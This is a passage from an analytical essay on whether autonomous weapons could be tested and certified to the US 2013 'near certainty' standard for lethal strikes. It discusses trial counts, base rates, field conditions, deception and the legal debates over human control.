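| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The evaluator has to fix the number of trials in advance, because continuing after each failure until the results look good will overstate the machine's reliability. The machine also has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass. To have a 90% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, it needs a true failure rate of about one in 2,800.

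The same arithmetic applies to people. By the official count, one of the 53 strikes in 2016 killed a non-combatant. The true failure rate could still have been as high as about 9%, so the record does not show that officials met even a 95% standard. Strikes in the field would also be too few to show whether a machine met the rule. The government counted 473 strikes in the seven years to 2015, and ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% would take more than six times as many.

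The trials must also be separate events. Consecutive frames of one video show nearly the same thing, so a system that misreads one will probably misread the next. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) used a new European military dataset with 3,316 frames. The frames come from 80 videos, and only 13 of those were filmed from the air, all at one site in France. In the table, this dataset should count as closer to 13 trials than to 3,316. A weapon meant for deserts, forests and towns needs a full set of trials in each, unless someone can show that the terrain does not affect its performance.

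Simulation can supply the numbers cheaply, and a Pentagon guidebook on testing autonomous systems (DoD, 2025) recommends using it extensively. But simulated trials are only as reliable as the simulator is accurate. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) work with radar images generated from 3D models. They note that these images do not perfectly match measured ones, and that nobody knows in advance which objects will appear in a live environment.

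### Account for the base rate

A machine's accuracy does not by itself give the chance that the person it flags is a target. That also depends on the base rate, the share of the people it examines who really are lawful targets. In symbols:

P(target | flagged) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of targets the machine flags, and f is the share of other people it flags by mistake.

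A system that correctly classifies 99% of targets and 99% of non-targets would flag 99 targets and 999 non-targets if it scanned 100,000 people, of whom 100 were targets. Only about 9% of the 1,098 people flagged would be targets. If intelligence work had already narrowed the group to be scanned so that half were targets, 99% of those flagged would be targets.

To reach 99% in the crowd, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 non-targets. Demonstrating that would take a test on about 300,000 non-targets with no false alarms.

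The 2013 Guidance assumed that officials had already approved a name and that intelligence had placed the man somewhere. A machine that takes over at that point may perform very well, but much of the credit belongs to the people who narrowed the search. If a machine instead searches a province for anyone fitting a description, the initial probability that a given person is a target is just the share of targets in the population. A claim that a weapon is "99% accurate" is therefore incomplete without the base rate of targets among the people it will assess.

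The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the machine's mistakes are unrelated to those of the people who did the narrowing. If the machine and the analysts both treat rifles as a sign of militancy, as analysts may have done at Radda, the machine's agreement adds almost no evidence.

### Test what changes in the field

A test result holds for conditions like those of the test. The US advocacy group ARI relays an account of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone footage. Its early training images came from the American war in Afghanistan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, US forces tried to use the software to track refugees, but it was of little use until the programme added satellite images of Ukraine.

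Liezenga and colleagues measured this kind of gap by testing eight types of detector, none trained on military images, on their new dataset. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are false; a perfect score is 100%. The best score on aerial images was 27.1%. For small objects in those images, no detector exceeded 10% on a stricter version of the score. The detectors lost some points for trivial errors, such as drawing a box that left out a tank's gun barrel, and a system trained on the right imagery should do much better. The researchers conclude that such training is still crucial.

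The type of error also matters. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments with road scenes, finds that changed conditions hurt detectors mainly by making them miss objects. Recalibrating a detector's scores does not guarantee any particular miss rate in the new conditions. When a detector misses a pedestrian, a car does not brake for that person, and in a strike an occupied street appears clear.

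Deception is harder to test because an opponent chooses the conditions. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar target recognition, lists camouflage and intentional interference among the obstacles to using such systems in the field. In a demonstration that ARI cites, a few pieces of tape caused an image classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. An enemy who finds such a trick can repeat it, so failures are no longer independent and the trial counts in the table do not apply. Testers need a team that tries to fool the machine, and they should report how much knowledge and effort the team needed to succeed.

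Testers need to measure separately how well the system finds hidden people. They can put volunteers in rooms, under trees and inside vehicles, and record what share the system finds in each place. Behind a thick wall the share may be zero, and an "all clear" then gives no more evidence that civilians are absent than it did at the compound that held Weinstein and Lo Porto. If one such compound in 20 holds a prisoner, the all clear will be wrong 5% of the time, however well the system detects people in view. A proper test would include scenes in which the system should hold fire because its sensors cannot show whether civilians are present.

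### What a test range cannot supply

Organisers can test parts of both claims on a test range, because they have placed everyone there and know where each person is. They can find out whether a system picks a particular volunteer out of a crowd of similar men, or whether it notices a child walking into view.

Civilian status is different because it is partly a legal judgement. A volunteer who plays a farmer with a rifle is a civilian only because the scriptwriter made him one. A machine that classifies him correctly has matched the scriptwriter's idea of how farmers behave, and it may do no better in Yemen than the scriptwriter would.

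The dataset of Liezenga and colleagues shows how far current tests are from answering this question. To compare models trained on civilian pictures, the researchers merged tanks and family cars into a single "vehicle" class, so even a perfect score would show only that a system can find people and vehicles. They note that a human operator would have to assess the threat.

Footage of real operations shows real people, but the labels come from analysts, who can be wrong. If analysts recorded the men at Radda as militants, a machine trained and scored on those labels would be marked correct for repeating their mistake.

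Armed forces could gather better evidence by running a machine alongside real operations, with no ability to fire, and comparing its choices with the facts that emerge later. This would be slow because there are so few such strikes, and any dispute about who the dead were would also make the machine's choices harder to judge.

### Proposals for testing and certification

The Pentagon has issued several documents on testing these systems. A DoD manual (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers testing during development, including adversarial tests, monitoring while the system runs, and certifications for particular tasks. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds "calibrated trust", which broadly means that users should rely on a system only as far as its performance warrants. For an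 autonomous weapon, the user is the commander who decides to activate it.

It is less clear how firmly this guidance leads to numerical pass marks. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the core documents for buying software are less specific about statistical criteria and changed conditions. Supplementary guidance from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office provides the missing detail.

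Several proposals rely on an assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims in real use. Jin and Kapusta (2025) offer a claims-based framework of this kind for Pentagon AI. The near certainty rule fits the format well because its two conditions can serve as the claims. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) identify the argument as the difficult part. They reviewed 240 testing practices to see whether they suit AI agents that choose their own sources of information and remember earlier tasks. An agent that accumulates memories is no longer quite the system that was tested. They recommend narrow claims about a bounded mission, an expiry date for the evidence, and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. Their subject is command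 systems, but an expiry date makes sense for any weapon whose software or surroundings change.

Levy and Perl would measure something narrower, which is how often small random changes to an input would lead the system to a wrong answer. In their second stage, a tester estimates this by making many such changes. The tester needs no access to the system's inner workings, and on small networks the estimates came within 1% of exact calculations. However, the method starts from inputs that the system already classifies correctly, so it measures how stable the correct answers are rather than the system's overall accuracy. It also excludes deliberate attacks, which a weapon's designers have to expect.

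ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing gaps in its training data, the conditions in which testers validated it, its known failure modes, and the uses for which it is not certified. Officials reviewing a weapon under Directive 3000.09 could ask for the same information. The card alone would not provide a failure rate, but its list of excluded uses could prevent some failures that better accuracy cannot fix. For example, if a weapon's sensors cannot see indoors, the card could rule out attacks on buildings that might hold captives.

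## Whether this is the right standard for autonomous weapons

No official or scholar appears to have proposed the 2013 rule as a standard autonomous weapons must meet. The comparison is an inference from two separate bodies of US policy, one on when to carry out counterterrorism strikes and one on how to develop and field weapons that select their own targets.

Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, comes closest to connecting the near certainty rule with autonomous weapons. Bell, a colonel writing for the US Army War College, treats "signature strikes", in which the United States attacked unidentified people because their behaviour looked militant, as a precedent for autonomous weapons. He lists near certainty among the limits that the Obama administration set, and notes critics' complaint that officials could interpret those limits broadly. He recommends software whose reasoning a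 commander can follow and a record of every engagement that investigators can check, but does not suggest holding a machine to the near certainty standard.

Another of Bell's precedents counts against borrowing the rule unchanged. Treaties between the world wars tried to restrain submarine attacks on merchant ships, and Bell blames their failure partly on a lack of clear operational definitions. The released text of the 2013 Guidance does not define "near certainty" either.

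### What Directive 3000.09 asks

The Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic testing and for senior officials to review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. One stated aim, in the text that Scharre (2023) annotates, is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no required level of certainty for an individual strike.

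A weapon could therefore pass the review and still attack a house when nobody is nearly certain who is inside. Drones flown by a crew can also break the near certainty rule, as the one that hit the wedding convoy near Radda probably did.

The review is also less of a barrier than it sounds. Officials can waive it for urgent military need, and in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The directive does not bind the CIA, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. An autonomous CIA drone could therefore be subject to the government's strike policy but not to its only policy on autonomous weapons.

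The January 2023 version of the directive still seems to be in force, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) relies on its definitions. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Officials applying the 2013 Guidance to a known terrorist had selected him by name, so a drone sent to find and kill him might not count as autonomous. The drone would still have to identify him on camera, and the strike could fail the near certainty rule if that identification was not certain enough.

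### Who has to be certain

The 2013 Guidance made people responsible for the judgement. If officials use a machine's output as one piece of evidence and then decide for themselves, the rule can stay as written. They must assess how reliable the output is, as they would with an informant's report. Raman and colleagues describe a chain in which intelligence staff build a case, officials approve it, and drone operators influence the judgement because they have watched the target for so long. Software could be another source of observations in that chain.

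Such chains lose information. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, reconstructs an attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010. A Predator drone followed vehicles for about three and a half hours while they changed direction several times and ended up about 12 kilometres from US troops. Analysts watching the video told the drone's crew that children were present. The crew did not pass this decisive evidence on to the ground force, which decided to attack and called in helicopters. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

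People can also defer to a machine without checking its output. In Iraq in April 2003, a Patriot air defence system classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without checking the track, and seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. If an official approves a strike because a screen shows "99%", the approval adds no evidence beyond the machine's estimate.

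Sari argues that when a weapon selects its own target, people and the machine share the work of verifying it. He divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. His simplest example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for enemy radars. Before launch, people decide that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals and set how closely a signal must match. The Harpy then detects a signal, compares it with the library and dives if the match is close enough.

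On this account, near certainty would become a threshold that someone sets before launch. The officials would be certain about the weapon's general performance, and the weapon would apply the threshold to a particular object. This reading of the rule is workable only if the weapon's scores are well calibrated in the conditions where it will be used.

The near-certainty standard works better for radars than for people. The Harpy recognises its target by the signal that makes it a hostile radar. Sari contrasts this with a weapon trained to recognise artillery or missile launchers by their appearance, which serves as a proxy for the legally relevant features. Such proxies are much less reliable when the target is a man in civilian clothes, because membership of an armed group has no visible signature, and carrying a rifle in rural Yemen is poor evidence of it. Sari notes that the International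 Committee of the Red Cross recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly.

Human Rights Watch (2016) goes further and doubts that fully autonomous weapons could reliably comply with the law, because reason and judgement are so hard to program. Tests could in principle refute this prediction about performance, at least for narrow tasks. It is most convincing for deciding whether an armed man is a fighter or a farmer.

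In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell accepts that computers may one day do what experienced battlefield lawyers do. But she argues that even a machine that could replicate a human conscience should not make the decision to kill, because nobody can hold it accountable. No test result could answer this objection, even one showing that the machine is 99% reliable.

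One reply is that the commander who launches the weapon remains accountable. Under the draft text being discussed at the United Nations in 2026, responsibility cannot pass to machines. O'Connell anticipates this reply and argues that a person who programmed a weapon months earlier has no meaningful part in the killing. But accountability for human mistakes is already limited. CNA observes that only intentional acts and serious negligence count as war crimes, and the inspector general who examined the 2021 Kabul strike found no violation of law. With a ban, there would still be someone to blame for a deliberate or reckless killing. A ban would do less for the families of people killed by honest mistakes, which are the failures the near certainty rule mostly concerns.

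### Launch or impact

A drone crew can stop an attack until shortly before the missile hits. An autonomous weapon may have no link to anyone after launch, so it matters when the certainty has to exist.

Suppose officials are 99% sure at launch that a site is free of civilians. Suppose also that in every ten minutes there is a 2% chance that one arrives and stays. After two and a half hours, about as long as a Harpy can search according to one account that Sari cites, the probability that the site is still clear is

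0.99 × 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 73%

The figures are invented, but any certainty about a place where people live will decline in this way unless someone or something looks again. A rule that applied only at launch would therefore permit attacks that nobody was nearly certain about when the weapon struck.

The Red Cross accepts that the legal assessment takes place at launch. In its view, only people may make that assessment, so before they activate the weapon they must assess every strike it might carry out in its area and period of operation. This requires tight limits on area, duration and type of target, because without them nobody could foresee enough to make the assessment.

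Sari thinks this misreads the duty. It concerns the specific object the attacker is going to hit, and no such object exists yet when the operator activates the weapon. An operator who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets still does not know whether the shape below is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari argues that if only people may decide that, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion that neither the Red Cross nor most states accept. If such weapons can be lawful, the machine must perform part of the verification. He finds nothing in the relevant article of Additional Protocol I that reserves all of it for humans.

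The same logic applies to the 2013 rule, because both of its conditions concern the moment of impact. They must be checked as late as possible, and if the communications link is down, only the weapon can check them.

What such a check would involve depends on the weapon. A Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, but that tells it nothing about a family living beside the antenna. Sari sets out three ways of dealing with civilians once the weapon has chosen a target:

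- send the sensor data back to people, which takes time and needs a working link;
- have the machine weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which by near universal agreement current systems cannot do;
- program it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

Sari says the last option severely limits the weapon's usefulness in ordinary war because so many targets have something civilian nearby. But it suits the near certainty rule, which did not allow civilian deaths or injuries to be weighed against military advantage. A machine following the rule would need to detect people and hold fire when it could not rule out their presence. Sari warns that avoiding all damage to civilian objects would be harder than avoiding harm to people, but the near certainty condition covered only death and injury.

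O'Connell wants a human being to decide "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". Uruzgan lends some support to her view, because the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people running in the bright clothes that Afghan women wear, though nobody had told them to look for colour. A machine would have stopped only if its designers or its training had prepared it for a cue like that.

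CNA's evidence also shows how unreliable last-minute judgement can be. Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. In Kunar in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw figures moving rocks on a ridge, one with what looked like a slung weapon. They killed one girl and wounded four, aged between 6 and 17, who had been cutting grass with sickles. From 2009, the NATO-led force moved more of the work of protecting civilians to the planning stage, including long observation to learn what normal life in a place looked like. Civilian casualties fell over time without apparent harm to its missions. CNA concludes that control of the trigger alone protects civilians poorly. That is a good argument against relying on a late human decision, but a late check may still be needed after careful planning.

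### Planned strikes and fast wars

The 2013 rule was meant for planned strikes, in which operators had time to watch and wait. But armed forces mostly want autonomous weapons for situations in which an enemy jams the radio link or a missile arrives too fast for a person to respond.

Ukraine is the obvious example. A *New York Times Magazine* story by C.J. Chivers, reprinted in part by the Connecticut Debate Association, describes the development of AI-assisted drones there. It opens with a pilot flying a small quadcopter towards an occupied village near the Russian border, after a surveillance drone had spotted signs of an enemy drone team. The targets are soldiers in a conventional war, and no committee approves them by name. There is an unconfirmed report that a weapon that finds and attacks targets unaided was tested in Ukraine. Even if this is true, the test took place in the kind of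 war zone that the near certainty rule exempted.

Applying the rule in active combat would prohibit the use of most weapons, including crewed ones. An infantry unit under fire is seldom nearly certain of anything. It would also be odd to forbid a machine to fire on a tank at 90% confidence while allowing a frightened conscript to do so at 60%.

The settings differ in difficulty as well as speed. CNA suggests starting where civilians are rare or easy to tell apart, such as under water and in air defence, and moving to harder settings only after learning from the results. A weapon hunting submarines might satisfy a near certainty condition about civilians because hardly any are there. Bell would also allow more autonomy in large-scale combat between armies than in counterterrorism. For operations without communications, his default would be to hold fire, with exceptions that commanders approve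 in advance and strict limits on time and area.

The rule therefore fits best where autonomy is least useful. If officials have days to prepare and a clear link to the drone, they can keep a crew in control and let software assist. They would have reason to use full autonomy mainly if a terrorist group, or a state protecting it, could cut the link. The officials might then have near certainty when the drone took off but be unable to update that judgment during the flight.

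O'Connell would reject autonomous strikes in that setting for a more basic reason. Outside armed conflict, she argues, the law allows only the force needed to save a life immediately, and missiles endanger too many bystanders to meet that standard. On her reading, better identification could not make such a strike lawful, whether a person or a machine carried it out.

### The ordinary law of war as the test

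Michael Schmitt, whose work with Schauss supplied the formula for tolerable doubt, thinks existing law is sufficient. His *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013) responds to an earlier Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban. He argues that weapons unable to meet the legal standards are already unlawful, so banning them adds nothing, and that if some can meet the standards, a ban would give up weapons that might reduce harm to civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters governs how commanders use weapons and cannot support a blanket prohibition on existing or near-future autonomous weapons.

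This makes near certainty an optional extra, which a government may adopt for machines or not. It does not supply a clear test in its place, because states disagree about how much doubt the law tolerates. Sari collects their positions:

| Source | Standard for attacking |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary | Even slight doubt means seeking more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
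| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | Target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
| United States | Honest belief in good faith, beyond mere speculation |

Read on its own, Norway's wording would allow an attack at 51% certainty. An engineer told to build a weapon that "complies with the law of war" could not get a threshold from this list. Sari agrees with Schmitt and Schauss that looking for a fixed threshold is a mistake.

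Just Security argues that the law itself may require something close to near certainty for the planned strikes the 2013 rule covered. This is the strongest reason not to treat near certainty as optional. If the argument is right, Schmitt's test and the 2013 rule give much the same answer about whether a target is lawful in those strikes, and they differ only in combat.

In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook agrees with Schmitt that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful, but considers them so different from earlier weapons that he would also require "meaningful human control". That standard concerns who is in charge, so a strike could meet it and still kill the wrong person, as strikes by human crews have done.

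A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, involved a similar disagreement. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying they were not yet reliable enough. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Its position resembles Schmitt's in making the law the only limit. Better evidence of reliability could in principle change Anthropic's position, but not O'Connell's.

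### Better than people

The roboticist Ronald Arkin would compare autonomous weapons with human soldiers. According to O'Connell, he believes software can take account of proportionality, uncertainty and an enemy's surrender. John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School has predicted that artificial intelligence would commit fewer ethical lapses than a human force. The Daily Signal's *We Shouldn’t Be So Worried About Killer Robots* (2015) uses the strike that killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto to argue that opponents of such weapons overlook human error. Software watching the same video would not have seen the hidden hostages either, which weakens the example.

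CNA wants states to measure and compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. It suggests that if autonomous weapons do so less often, the law might even oblige states to use them as a "feasible precaution".

Comparing a machine with human crews can lead to a different conclusion than the near certainty rule. If crews killed a non-combatant in 5% of strikes and a machine did so in 2%, the machine would do better than the crews but still fail a 99% standard. Refusing to use it would then lead to more deaths, provided that crews would have carried out the same strikes. They might not have, because O'Connell worries that killing with robots is already too easy, and a government with a cheap autonomous weapon might order strikes that it would never have sent a crew to make. The human failure rate is irrelevant to those extra strikes, so only an absolute standard would protect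 non-combatants from them.

Comparisons also have to use results from the field. A study that CNA cites found that the rate of civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan was ten times higher for drones than for manned aircraft, although many people had expected drones to be safer for civilians because of their cameras and small warheads. CNA attributes this to complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing, and limits the finding to that time and place. An autonomous weapon that did extremely well on a test range could likewise harm more civilians than expected if it received bad intelligence.

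International negotiators had not settled on either kind of standard by mid-2026. A group of government experts in Geneva has been drafting rules under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. Its June 2026 text requires an appropriate level of human judgement and control, depending on the context and the weapon. Several delegations have objected that this is too vague, and Sari finds that the text gives little guidance on how to verify a target.
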